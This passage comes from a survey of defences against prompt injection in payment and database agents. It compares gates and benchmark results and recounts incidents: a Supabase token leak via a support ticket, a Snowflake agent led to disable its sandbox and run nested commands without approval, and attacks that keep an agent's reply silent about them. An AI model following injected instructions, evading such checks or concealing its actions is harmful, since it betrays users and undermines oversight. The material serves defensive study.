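2. AttriGuard prepares several versions of the retrieved text that keep the facts the task needs but weaken anything that could act as a command.
3. It gives the agent the same history with the weakened text in place of the original, and lets it choose its next action again.
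4. If a similar enough call appears, the original call runs. If not, AttriGuard treats the call as the product of an injection and blocks it.

The rerun keeps the agent's actual earlier steps. If the agent started over, small random differences would accumulate, and a legitimate call might disappear for reasons unrelated to the file. The comparison allows differences in wording but should detect a changed argument.

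After the commands are weakened, the user's request still gives the agent a reason to pay the electricity company, but little remains to prompt the second transfer. The decision depends on how the agent model behaves in the rerun, and He and colleagues say they cannot prove that the defence is robust.

AttriGuard was tested with four models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. None of four kinds of static attack succeeded. Benign utility fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled. Adaptive attacks based on the methods of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini-2.5 as the agent. They succeeded 29.5% to 82.0% of the time against other defences that had done well on the static attacks.

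MELON, an earlier defence, reverses the test by hiding the user's task and rerunning the agent. A call that still appears probably came from the retrieved text. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, MELON hardly affected utility without an attack, but cut utility under attack from 43.2% to 24.6% with GPT-4o-mini. It often flagged legitimate calls when an attack was present.

### Checking where the authority came from

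In three recent systems, retrieved text can influence which calls the agent proposes, but a call runs only if something other than that text authorizes it. The systems differ in what counts as authorization and in how much of the check they leave to a model.

ROPE relies mostly on fixed code. Before deployment, a model lists every tool parameter that could do harm, such as the payee of a transfer, and gives each a default rule on where its value may come from. A person then reviews the list. The remaining steps happen for each task:

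1. A model called the router reads the user's request and trusted facts about the account, but no tool results. It may adjust the rules to suit the request.
2. As the agent works, fixed code records the origin of each piece of text. Trusted origins are the user, a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, and the user's own records.
3. Before a transfer, fixed code checks that the payee appears in full in text from an origin that the rule accepts.

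For a rule $m$ with accepted origins $A(m)$, the values it admits at step $t$ are

$$\text{Adm}_t(m) = \{v : v \text{ occurs whole in some } c \in C_t(a),\ a \in A(m)\},$$

where $C_t(a)$ is the text received so far from origin $a$. The condition that the value occurs whole means that a trusted text containing a long account number does not also admit a shorter number hidden inside it. Ma and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker could write can never reach a parameter under such a rule. The proof assumes that the platform's labels are truthful, that the user's records start out clean and that the list of harmful parameters is complete.

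One of the failed tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests is almost identical to the electricity bill example. The user asked the agent to fetch a bill from the company's website and pay it, and the agent proposed a payment of 1,810 to the account on the bill. No attacker was present, but ROPE refused the payment because the account appeared only on the bill. Ma and colleagues observe that the rule refuses both the legitimate payee and an injected replacement. Across their benign runs, ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the tasks that failed. In 83 of these, it blocked the call because the legitimate value came only from text an attacker could have written.

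The user can sometimes avoid this by naming the source. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill that the company emailed, and the platform has authenticated the company's address, ROPE can accept an account number from that email. A standalone file or a web page has no such authentication. Authentication also would not help if an attacker had taken over the company's mailbox, because the attacker's message would come from the company's real address.

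On AgentDyn, static attacks succeeded 37.4% to 61.8% of the time against four undefended models, and at most 0.3% of the time with ROPE. With ROPE, the agents kept 59% to 84% of their benign utility, which is the share of tasks they complete when not under attack. For GPT-4o-mini, that share fell from 46.7% to 36.7%. On the three AgentDojo suites that Ma and colleagues tested, 3.7% to 4.6% of attacks succeeded, but none succeeded in the simulated bank.

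The router adds one model call per task, and the checks on individual tool calls need no model. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 36.7% of benign tasks. With any of three cheaper models, it completed 20.0% to 23.3%, and 1.6% to 5.8% of attacks succeeded because those routers loosened more of the rules. Forbidding the router to loosen any default rule stopped every attack but reduced benign task completion with the cheaper routers to between 15.0% and 18.3%.

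*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar principle. The user or the operator must authorise the operation and its target, while other values, such as the amount, may come from retrieved text. A small trained network receives the trusted text, the outside text, the proposed action and an alternative, each marked with its role. It estimates how well each action would turn out and chooses the better one, but no code enforces the principle. In theory, the network can reject the attacker's transfer and still let the agent pay the bill, whereas most gates can only block.

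In the AgentDojo test, the alternative was a complete second attempt at the task. The agent had to carry out both attempts in a copy of the simulated environment before the network chose between them, so an operator would have to run each task twice, somewhere without real consequences. With Gemma 4 31B as the agent, 0.28% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 87.6% of 97 benign tasks. SecAlign, which trains the model itself to ignore injected instructions, completed one more task but allowed 3.46% of attacks. Yan and colleagues trained the network on labelled outcomes from the same benchmark, though from different user tasks, and did not test attacks adapted to the network.

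*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes a third system, SARA, which keeps separate records of what prompted a call and what authorises it. A component called the Action Probe examines each tool result on its own and records any actions the text could prompt, without classifying the text as malicious or harmless. Once it has recorded such an action, every later call with real effects needs a full review. To pass, the goal, the sequence of steps and the values in the call must all be supported by the user's request and the results of earlier authorised calls.

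SARA also prevents a value from gaining authority when the agent repeats it. If the agent copies the attacker's account number into a note and later reads the note back, the number now comes from a file the agent wrote, but SARA still has its original source on record. ROPE has a similar safeguard, which restricts what the agent can write into any record that ROPE later trusts.

Across four main test settings on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, at most 0.63% of attacks on SARA succeeded. Its reviews depend partly on a model's judgement about meaning, and the paper counts a mistaken approval as a failure of the defence. SARA lets retrieved text fill in details of a task the user has authorised but does not let it add a recipient. The electricity bill would be difficult to judge under this rule because its account number could be seen as a detail of the authorised payment or as a new recipient.

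### When only the account number changes

As the earlier bill example showed, telling a false account number from a genuine one takes a fact from outside the file. A more careful record of the source doesn't help, because both numbers really did come from the bill. The gates handle this case in different ways:

| Gate | What makes the decision | A payment to an account that appears only in the bill |
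|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Fixed code | Runs if the policy lets files supply payees |
| PlanGuard | Fixed code, then a model if the values differ | Goes to the model, which has no account number to compare it with |
| AttriGuard | Reruns of the agent | Probably runs, because the number is a fact the task needs |
| PROVISO | A trained network | Fails the stated principle, but the network may still choose it |
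| ROPE | Fixed code, with rules that a model chose from the request | Does not run unless the router has lifted the restriction |
| SARA | A model's judgement, using recorded evidence | Depends on whether the number counts as a detail or a new recipient |

None of these gates can detect the false number from the bill and the request alone. ROPE comes closest to safety, because by default it keeps the money from the attacker, but the electricity company doesn't get paid either. If the router lifts the restriction so that the agent can pay new suppliers, the false number passes too. In Ma and colleagues' tests, seven attacks succeeded because the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that the attacker could write. The protection that He and colleagues claim for AttriGuard excludes such cases, as well as open to-do lists.

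The answer changes if the user gives the account number in the request. In Yan and colleagues' example of how PROVISO works, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice directs the payment to account C. PlanGuard's planner would also have account B in its plan, and ROPE would find no trusted text containing account C. Yan and colleagues tested a version of this in which the user authorised an invoice, and ledger links and payment notes disagreed with the invoice in a quarter of cases. PROVISO achieved 88.5% utility, and fewer than 0.4% of transfers were unsafe. However, the invoice in that test was trusted, so the network could check the other records against a reliable one.

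When the request doesn't contain the account number, a verified payee list like ScopeGate's could serve the same purpose if it also linked each account to a supplier. The gate would look up the electricity company's account and refuse a payment to any other. The supplier's name has to come from the user or a contract. If the gate took it from the bill, an attacker who could change the name there could divert the money to a different supplier on the list.

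A purchase order is the buyer's own record of what it agreed to buy, from whom and at what price. It would expose an attacker who raised the amount on a bill, which a payee list cannot do. But it may not contain the supplier's bank details, in which case the gate needs both records. With $R(s)$ as the verified account of supplier $s$ and $L(s)$ as the amount still owed under the order, the gate allows a payment of $v$ to account $a$ only if

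$$a = R(s) \quad \text{and} \quad v \leq L(s).$$

This would let the genuine bill be paid and stop the altered one, without judging the text. Somebody still has to keep the records up to date. A supplier that has really changed banks sends a bill that looks exactly like the altered one, and the only safe way to tell them apart is to contact the supplier using details that did not come from the bill.

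Most of the gates could use such a record. CaMeL's policy could include the lookup, and PlanGuard's planner could receive the list along with the request. ROPE already has a rule that accepts values from the user's own records, but the router has to select it for the task because the default payee rule does not include those records. AttriGuard has no step for checking a record, so it would need a second gate.

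### What happens when the attacker rewrites the text

Many of the low attack success rates so far come from static attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters with an automatic attacker. The attacker plants text in something the agent will read and receives only the result, whether the attack worked or not. A separate model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, suggests why earlier attempts succeeded or failed and writes a new one. After six rounds, AutoDojo keeps the new text that worked for the most user tasks.

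They tried this against ten defences and five agent models. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on three AgentDojo suites, attack success rose as follows:

| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier screens tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | A model cleans tool results | 12.6% | 33.4% |
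| DRIFT | A plan from the request, with a model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard scored perfectly against static attacks, but more than a quarter of the rewritten attacks succeeded. DRIFT held up better here. But in a related test, where Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo on AgentDyn with Qwen3-235B as the agent, attack success against DRIFT rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

AutoDojo barely changed the success rate of attacks against defences that trace values to their sources. On the AgentDojo suites, the attack success rate against ROPE rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on any of three models, and with GPT-4o-mini it fell from 3.7% to 2.8%. The rate can fall because AutoDojo has to produce text that differs from the attacks it started with, and the new text may be less effective. *AutoDojo* rates CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it also lost the most benign utility on four of the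 five models.

The results also depend on how much the user leaves open. The static attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the request let the retrieved text determine the action, such as "do everything on my to-do list". It succeeded in 63.9% of cases when the user specified the action but not its values, such as paying the bill in a named file, and in 43.3% for the most specific requests. PIGuard and similar filters have trouble with open requests because an attacker can present the injection as ordinary data, such as another item on the list.

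AutoDojo changes the wording of an attack but not its goal, so it is a hard test for a classifier but an easy one for a gate with fixed rules. Like AgentDojo's banking tests, it leaves out cases where the bill has been altered or the attacker is already a known payee. AutoDojo and ROPE share four authors, so another group still needs to confirm ROPE's good result.

### Whether the agent's reply reveals the attack

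If a gate lets a bad payment through, the user might still notice it in the agent's final reply and call the bank. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often this chance exists. They call a successful attack overt if the reply reveals it and covert if the reply doesn't. Every success is one or the other, so the attack success rate is the sum of the two rates:

$$\text{ASR} = \text{CSR} + \text{OSR},$$

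where CSR is the covert success rate and OSR the overt one. A model, GPT-4o, reads each reply and looks for signs of the attack, such as an account number that was not in the user's request. Lee and colleagues checked its labels against those of a second model and of people.

They first examined 2,087 successful runs of existing attacks. In 67.7% of the covert runs, the agent returned to the user's task after the attacker's action, before replying. In 70.9% of the overt runs, the attacker's action was the last thing the agent did. The likely reason is that agents tend to report their most recent work. An agent can therefore fail to mention an attack without intending to deceive the user.

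Lee and colleagues then designed an attack to make covert outcomes more common and compared it with four existing attacks on all 949 AgentDojo pairs, using four agent models and five defences. The new attack had the highest covert success rate on every model, exceeding the strongest existing attack by 3.79 to 12.01 percentage points. It also had the highest rate under all five defences, including one in which a model checks whether each call serves the user's task.

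An operator therefore shouldn't rely on the agent's reply to reveal what a gate missed. A receipt that ordinary code compiles from the calls that ran would be safer, because it would list the second transfer even if the reply left it out. But a receipt arrives after the money has gone, and it would help little with the altered bill. The agent would truthfully report that it had paid the electricity bill. If it also gave the account number, Lee and colleagues' method would probably count the attack as overt, but a user who had never seen the company's real number would have no reason to object.

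### Why the results do not form a ranking

PlanGuard and AttriGuard reached an attack success rate of zero, PROVISO reached 0.28%, and ROPE reached at most 0.3% on AgentDyn. Ranking the four by these figures would mean very little.

Much of the difference between such figures can come from the agent model. In *AutoDojo*, the static attack worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 agent only 0.3% of the time, so any defence would have looked nearly perfect. Gong and Deng, by contrast, made their agent easier to attack by telling it to obey commands in tool results. The model also affects utility. DRIFT completed 84.5% of benign AgentDojo tasks with Gemma 4 31B in Yan and colleagues' tests, but only 45.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 in *AutoDojo*. With no defence, Haiku completed 70.2%.

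The tasks also differ. Yan and colleagues used all four AgentDojo suites, while the DRIFT figure from *AutoDojo* covers three. InjecAgent, which Gong and Deng used, gives the agent prepared inputs and does not run a whole task. AgentDyn has more tasks that depend on what the agent reads, and gates tend to lose utility on such tasks. Scoring can vary too. Ma and colleagues corrected three attack goals that could count as successful even when the gate had blocked the harmful call, and they applied the correction to every defence they tested. Other papers may use the original scores.

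A fair comparison holds the model, the attack and the tasks constant. The ROPE tests on AgentDyn do this for one member of each family of gates. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini under the static attack:

| Defence | Approach | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| CaMeL | Tracks values through a program | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Compares calls with a plan | 3.2% | 18.3% |
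| MELON | Reruns the agent | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| ROPE | Checks the origin of each value | 0.3% | 36.7% |

ROPE has by far the best balance here, but the comparison comes from the ROPE paper itself, and three of its authors also helped create AgentDyn. DRIFT and MELON are only rough substitutes for PlanGuard and AttriGuard, which use different methods to avoid false alarms. ROPE's code is public, so another group could add PlanGuard, AttriGuard, PROVISO and SARA to the same test, along with a set of genuine and altered bills.

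## Demonstrations and designs for database agents

Payment gates check calls that have a few named fields, such as a transfer's recipient, amount and subject line, and a rule can refer to each field. Many database agents instead have one tool that takes a query as text and runs it, which makes rules much harder to write.

### Why a query is harder to judge than a charge

Most business databases use SQL, a language whose statements begin with words such as SELECT (read rows), INSERT (add rows), UPDATE (change rows) and DROP (delete a whole table). A gate on an SQL tool receives the same tool name every time, plus a single string that might read one row, copy a table, erase it, or do several of these at once. In an example from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), an agent is asked to summarise customer feedback, but an injection leads it to propose a single call that reads the table of users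 and then deletes the audit log. A gate that checked only the first word would find SELECT and allow the call.

A better gate parses the statement to determine which tables it touches and what it does to them. Even a perfect parser can't determine whether a read is harmful, because that depends on which rows come back and who sees them. Unlike a transfer, which specifies the receiving account, a query doesn't specify who will receive the data. The same query for a customer's phone number can be routine if the customer asked for it and a leak if a stranger did.

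Strangers write some database rows, such as support tickets, so an agent can also read an injected prompt when it runs exactly the query its user wanted.

### From job adverts to support tickets

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, made what they describe as the first study of prompt injections that produce harmful SQL. They built a website for job adverts with a chatbot that answered questions from the site's database. The chatbot used GPT-3.5 and an early version of LangChain, and handled each question in four steps:

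1. LangChain put the question into a prompt along with a description of the tables.
2. The model wrote an SQL query.
3. LangChain ran the query without checking it.
4. LangChain added the resulting rows to the prompt, and the model wrote an answer.

A simple version of the chatbot could run one query per question, and an agent version could run several. In both, the chatbot's database account could read and change every table.

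Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 30 times. With LangChain's standard prompt, anyone using the chatbot could delete a table, change another user's phone number or list everybody's details just by asking. They then instructed the model in the prompt never to change data and never to show one user's data to another. Attacks got past both instructions in every run. An attacker only had to claim to be another user to read that user's data.

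They also tested two indirect attacks, in which the attacker put text in a job advert. The first made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no jobs. It worked every time on the simple version and 60% of the time on the agent. The second made the agent replace a victim's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker take over the account. The agent then answered the visitor's original question and left out the malicious advert. This attack worked in every run with GPT-3.5, but they could not reproduce it with GPT-4.

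Those models are long out of date, so the success rates no longer mean much, but the mismatch in permissions is still relevant. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) revisits this type of attack and points out that the attacker is an outside visitor with no direct access to the database, while the chatbot's account can run any statement on any table. This makes the chatbot another confused deputy.

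In 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack on a widely used product. Supabase provides databases to software developers, and its MCP server lets a coding assistant such as Cursor run queries on them. In the scenario Willison (2025) describes in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets, one of which contains an attacker's instructions. Cursor follows them. It reads a private table of integration tokens, which are keys to other services, and posts the contents as a new message in the ticket. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

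The database had row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each account can see, but Cursor was connected through an administrative account that is exempt from those rules. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that the MCP server does not bypass row-level security, but acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true, because the rules can remain in force for customers while the administrative account is exempt.

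Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands in the results, and had experimented with models that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but didn't remove it. The company's main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data of a running service. Its 2026 documentation repeats this advice and describes the server as designed only for development and testing.

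A demonstration like this proves that a stranger's text can expose private rows in a particular setup. It can't show how many developers use that setup or how often a current model would follow the injected instructions. In September 2025, Supabase said that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. But it also said that many people who build software with AI assistants work directly in their production databases, so the setup is probably not rare.

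### Fixes in 2026, and a deleted table

Snowflake, which runs databases in the cloud, fixed a serious flaw in its command-line agent, Cortex Code CLI, in February 2026. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент Snowflake обошел собственную защиту, вышел за пределы контролируемой среды*, the security company PromptArmor found that an attack could start from text injected into a file, a search result or a database record. The agent's software checked commands before running them but did not check the commands nested inside them, so a dangerous command inside a harmless one could run without the user's approval. The injected text also got the agent to turn off the sandbox that limits its access to files and the network.

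A malicious script then used the agent's saved login tokens to send its own queries to the database. In a test, PromptArmor stole all the tables and then deleted them, and it estimated that the attack worked about half the time. A check on the agent's SQL tool would not have helped at this stage, because the script did not send its queries through the tool. Limits on the tokens' permissions would still have applied.

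The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes a leak with almost the same steps as the Supabase demonstration, but through a calendar instead of a database. Miggo Security hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When the user asked about their schedule, Gemini created a new event containing a summary of their private meetings. In many company calendars, the attacker could see that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

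An agent can also leak data without sending a message or writing to a database. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported weaknesses in Salesforce's agents that exposed customer records through DNS, the system that computers use to find a website's address. An attacker who runs a domain can see the names that other computers look up within it, including any private data an agent puts in those names.

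Migdal's *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (2026) describes a controlled demonstration of prompt injection, run by a company that sells a defence against it. A coding agent deleted a table of insurance claims while working on a routine software ticket. The instruction to delete the table came from a skill, a reusable file of instructions that the agent had loaded.

An agent can delete data by accident, without anyone trying to mislead it. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) classifies such mistakes separately from prompt injection. One of its examples is an agent that makes a change the company's process does not allow while updating users' statuses. A read-only connection prevents both accidental and malicious deletions, but tracing a command back to a stranger's text only helps against injections. Accidents also shouldn't count as evidence of how often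 injections succeed.

### A leak made of permitted calls

Suppose a shop has an agent that answers support tickets. It has an SQL tool, and its policy lets it read the tables of tickets and customers and add messages to ticket threads. An attacker opens a ticket whose text requests another customer's details. The agent then makes three calls:

1. **Ticket read.** It reads the new ticket.
2. **Customer lookup.** It reads the other customer's address and phone number.
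3. **Reply.** It posts them in the ticket's thread, where the attacker can read them.

The agent makes calls like these all day, because it can't help customers without reading their tickets, looking up their records and replying. A gate that considers each call in isolation therefore allows all three:

$$g(\text{ticket read}) = g(\text{lookup}) = g(\text{reply}) = \text{allow}.$$

The harm comes from the sequence, which carries data from a private row to someone who has no right to it.

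A single SQL INSERT statement can also combine the lookup and the reply by copying rows from one table to another. The phone number then never appears in the call or the model's context, so a gate that scans either for phone numbers would miss it.

The usual database controls have very different effects on this leak:

| Control | Effect on the leak | Where it is enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Only SELECT and INSERT allowed | None | Agent's software or database |
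| Read-only connection | Blocks the reply, but also every genuine reply | Database |
| Fixed query templates | Block the lookup if trusted code supplies the customer number | Usually the agent's software |
| Row-level security for the ticket's author | The lookup returns nothing | Database |
| Row and column limits | Reduce what the lookup returns | Columns in the database, rows often in software |
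| No outward writes after a private read | Blocks the reply, but also most genuine replies | Agent's software |

Limiting the types of statement an agent can run protects data from destruction more than from disclosure. Pedro and colleagues gave a bookstore application's chatbot a read-only database account and repeated their attacks. The read-only account stopped every attack that changed data, including the one that replaced an email address, but none that read private data.

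Setting such limits in the database is safer than setting them in the agent's software. The software has to predict what a statement will do, and in PostgreSQL, a common database system, a statement that looks like a read can call a function that changes data. The database checks the account's permissions when it carries out the change, however the statement is worded.

**Read-only connections.** In the Supabase demonstration, the agent leaked the stolen tokens by writing them to the database. Willison notes that a read-only connection would have prevented this, though he still considers a read-only server very risky. The agent might have another way to send data out, such as an email tool or a web browser. Supabase recommends read-only mode by default but doesn't require it. Glama, another software company, notes that the mode uses a special read-only database account, so the limit applies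 regardless of the model's output.

The shop's agent would still need some way to reply. If the shop gave it a separate tool for posting messages, the leak would go through that tool instead.

A read-only connection also doesn't keep injections out. *SQL Query Engine* (Ijaz, 2026) describes a system that turns questions into SQL and runs it over read-only connections. Before answering any questions, the system shows the model sample rows from each table to help it understand the data. If a stranger wrote one of those rows, an injection could reach the model before it writes any queries.

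**Query templates.** A developer can write the queries in advance and let the agent choose one and fill in the blanks. For the shop, a template might fetch the record of the customer who opened the current ticket, with ordinary code supplying the customer's number. The attacker's text then can't make the agent fetch another customer's record. If the model supplies the number, the attacker can influence it, as in Quarkslab's medical assistant. A database can also enforce templates if the agent's account may run only stored procedures, which are queries saved in the database. The agent can't answer a question that no template covers, such as which of a customer's orders used an expired voucher.

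**Row-level security** lets the database attach a condition to every query so that an account sees only certain rows. If the shop's agent connects on behalf of the person who opened the ticket, a lookup of anyone else returns nothing, even if the attacker controls the model completely.

Pedro and colleagues tested a similar method outside the database. Their program rewrote each query so that it could use only the current user's rows from a sensitive table. Rewriting took an average of 1.87 milliseconds and stopped both attacks that read other people's data. But such a program can misread an unusual query and protects only the queries that pass through it. TechTarget's *Securing data against AI attacks can't be a side project* argues for putting such rules in the database, where they apply to every route to the data.

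Whether row-level security blocks a lookup depends on whose permissions the agent uses. If the agent connects on behalf of a support worker who may see every customer, it can look up any of them. It should therefore have only the permissions of the person who wrote the ticket, even though a member of staff is running it. For each new ticket, it needs a new identity and an empty context, or it could still repeat what it read about the previous customer.

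Trusted code also has to set the current user's identity. Some applications store the user ID in a session variable that SQL can change, so an agent that writes its own SQL could switch to another user.

LangChain's standard prompt included instructions to fetch only a few rows and only the columns needed, but an injection could override them. A row cap enforced outside the model limits bulk copying but doesn't stop this leak, because the attacker wants only one row. Column permissions help more if the agent doesn't need phone numbers. In the Supabase demonstration, listing support tickets did not require the table of tokens, so denying access to that table would have prevented the leak.

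**Outward writes.** A gate that remembers earlier calls can block any call that sends data out after the agent has read something private:

$$\text{block}(c_t) \iff \text{outward}(c_t) \wedge \exists\, i < t : \text{private}(c_i).$$

This stops the leak without analyzing the ticket's wording. But it also stops the agent from telling customers where their own parcels are, because the agent looks up a private record before each of those replies.

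A more precise rule would compare who can read the message with who may see the data. Let $R(w)$ be the people who can read a message $w$, $D_t$ the rows the agent has read so far, and $A(d)$ the people who may see row $d$. The gate allows the message only if

$$R(w) \subseteq \bigcap_{d \in D_t} A(d).$$

The agent could then tell customers about their own orders but not anyone else's. If it read two customers' private records in one session, it could no longer write to either customer and would have to start again with an empty context. To apply the rule to a single INSERT that copies rows, the gate would have to classify the statement as both a read and a write.

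The agent's software usually has to enforce this, because the database receives separate statements and may have no record of who can read a thread. The software also needs a complete list of the ways data can leave, and a developer could easily omit calendar events and DNS lookups.

None of these controls would stop a prompt injection in a job advert from making a chatbot claim that there are no jobs. The attack works with permitted queries alone, because the chatbot reads the adverts it should read and then gives a false answer. Of the defences Pedro and colleagues tried, only a second language model that inspected query results stopped it. Each check took about 0.4 seconds, and they warn that the second model could also be vulnerable to prompt injection.

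### Writing the query before reading the data

All these controls limit what an injected agent can do. An alternative is to keep the injected text away from the model that writes the queries. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to an agent that answers business questions, such as which of two products will sell better. The agent writes SQL to fetch data and Python to analyse and chart it. In the unprotected version, the model reads the results and keeps revising both until it has no more changes to make. An attacker may control the question or some of the data.

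In the safer version, the model writes the query and the analysis code before any data comes back. Ordinary software runs both, and no language model reads the rows, so an instruction in a row can't influence the model. However, the model can't check whether the results answer the question.

A malicious question could still lead the model to write harmful Python, so they also recommend running the code in a sandbox, though they note that this wouldn't prevent private data from appearing in a chart. They consider asking the user to approve every step impractical, because the number of requests grows with every question and revision. They give reasons for these judgements but report no measurements.

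The design would suit a manager who wants a chart of sales by region. It would stop the leak at the shop because the model would never read any tickets, including the attacker's, so it also couldn't answer genuine ones.

Research on SQL agents gives some idea of how much the lost feedback improves accuracy. Ijaz's system prompts the model to repair a query that fails or returns nothing. On 75 questions about three purpose-built databases, repairs raised the best model's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, to 57.3%. On 437 questions from BIRD, a benchmark based on large real-world databases, they raised it by 4.6 points, to 49.0%.

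The system accepts a query as soon as it returns any rows, so the model repairs a query only after an error or an empty result. The improvement therefore didn't depend on the model reading the rows its queries returned. An operator might keep much of this benefit while hiding query results from the model, though error messages can quote data and would need filtering. The sample rows the model saw beforehand may also have helped.

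*AgentNLQ* (Bogdanov, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the model more feedback, including the results of successful queries, and reports 78.1% accuracy on BIRD. It also uses different models and adds detailed descriptions of the tables, so the higher score does not show how much the model gains by reading results.

### Letting the agent query freely

Summers and colleagues object that design patterns like those of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues restrict agents to predefined queries, so developers must predict all the data future tasks will need. They would rather let agents write any query and have the database control how data flows through it. An ordinary permission determines who can read a table or a row, while a data-flow rule can also depend on how a query combines rows. For example, a rule might let members of the public see an average only if it includes data from at least three people.

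Their prototype, FlowGuard, includes a rule against prompt injection. Every row has a mark that shows whether it has been sanitised, meaning that some check has found it safe for a model to read. Anything that a user or an agent writes starts without the mark. For a query $Q$ on a database $D$, the rule is

$$\forall o \in Q(D),\ \forall v \in D:\ (v \leadsto o) \Rightarrow \neg\,\text{Unsanitized}(v),$$

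where $v \leadsto o$ means that the stored value $v$ contributed to the output row $o$. If a result draws on even one unmarked row, FlowGuard removes that result. It does this by rewriting the query before the database runs it, so the filtering doesn't depend on the agent.

Summers and colleagues measured FlowGuard's speed but did not test any attacks, so they did not measure how well the rule against injections works. They used queries from TPC-H, a standard test of database performance, and a rule that removed results based on fewer than 1,500 rows. FlowGuard added almost no time to most of these queries, and some ran faster with it. Its overhead was at most a tenth that of two methods that record where each result came from. This suggests that a database can check simple flow rules with little slowdown.

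That rule depends on the check that marks rows as safe. At the shop, the agent could not see a new ticket until something approved it. Summers and colleagues suggest having a user validate the text or searching it for suspicious patterns. But a search for patterns could easily miss a polite request for a phone number, and the agent might save little work if an employee has to read and approve every ticket. The rule moves the problem of recognising an injection from the agent to the check without solving it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues got attacks past a similar check, the model that cleaned tool results.

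If the check approved the malicious ticket, the rule would not stop the rest of the leak, because FlowGuard examines one query at a time. When the agent copies a phone number from one result into its next statement, the database receives the number as new text and has no record of where it came from. Summers and colleagues acknowledge that flows across several queries, and through tools outside the database, are still unsolved.

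Summers and colleagues' objection to fixed patterns is fair for query templates but less so for Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' SQL agent, whose model can write any query as long as it does so before seeing the data. The two groups disagree about whether the model may read the results. For columns that contain only numbers, Summers and colleagues have the better case, because a number can't contain an instruction and the agent can safely use one result to plan its next query. For text from strangers, their approach needs a filter that reliably recognises injections. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' approach works without one but can't do any task that involves understanding the text.

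CaMeL is a partial compromise, since only a model without tools reads the untrusted text. Supabase recommends CaMeL to developers who run the whole system, including the model.

### How well the controls have been tested

There appear to be fewer comparative measurements of gates on database tools than of gates on payment tools. Pedro and colleagues' four defences together stopped all seven of their attacks, but the researchers had designed the defences with those attacks in mind. They measured the delay the defences caused but not how many genuine questions went unanswered.

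Aegis, the gate built by Yuan and colleagues, works with many kinds of tools, including databases. It extracts all the text from a proposed call, compares it with 22 suspicious patterns and then applies the operator's policy. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers put together, including 11 SQL injections. It also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them queries that used the word OR, which appears in many classic SQL injections. Since the 500 calls included file reads and web requests, the error rate for database queries alone must be higher.

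Patterns like these detect SQL that looks like an attack, but the lookup at the shop is an ordinary SELECT. Aegis might flag the reply, because one of its patterns matches personal data such as email addresses. But genuine replies often contain the customer's own email address, so an operator might well turn that pattern off. The pattern would also have nothing to match in the version of the leak that copies the data in a single INSERT.

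Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a more direct test, in which the maker of a policy tool replayed the Supabase attack and blocked it. The test shows that a policy can stop this attack, but a single replay by the tool's own developer doesn't show how the policy would handle other attacks or ordinary work.

A fairer comparison would need a simulated company like AgentDojo's bank, with private tables, tickets written by strangers and questions that require new queries. Researchers could then run the same agent with each control and count the private rows that reach an attacker and the genuine questions the agent answers. The second count would be more informative for row-level security. If the rules are correct and the agent can't change its identity, the database won't return another customer's row whatever query the model writes, but nobody can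 tell from the rules alone how much of its work a support agent could still do.

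## Live tests and attacks found in use

Many of the agents in the benchmark tests ran on small or older models, which may follow injected instructions more readily than the best models of 2026. If a model rarely proposes the attacker's call, a gate has less to stop. How often a model proposes it depends on the model, the setting and how many times the attacker can try.

### How often newer models follow injected instructions

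Anthropic publishes detailed figures in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. This is how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

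| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

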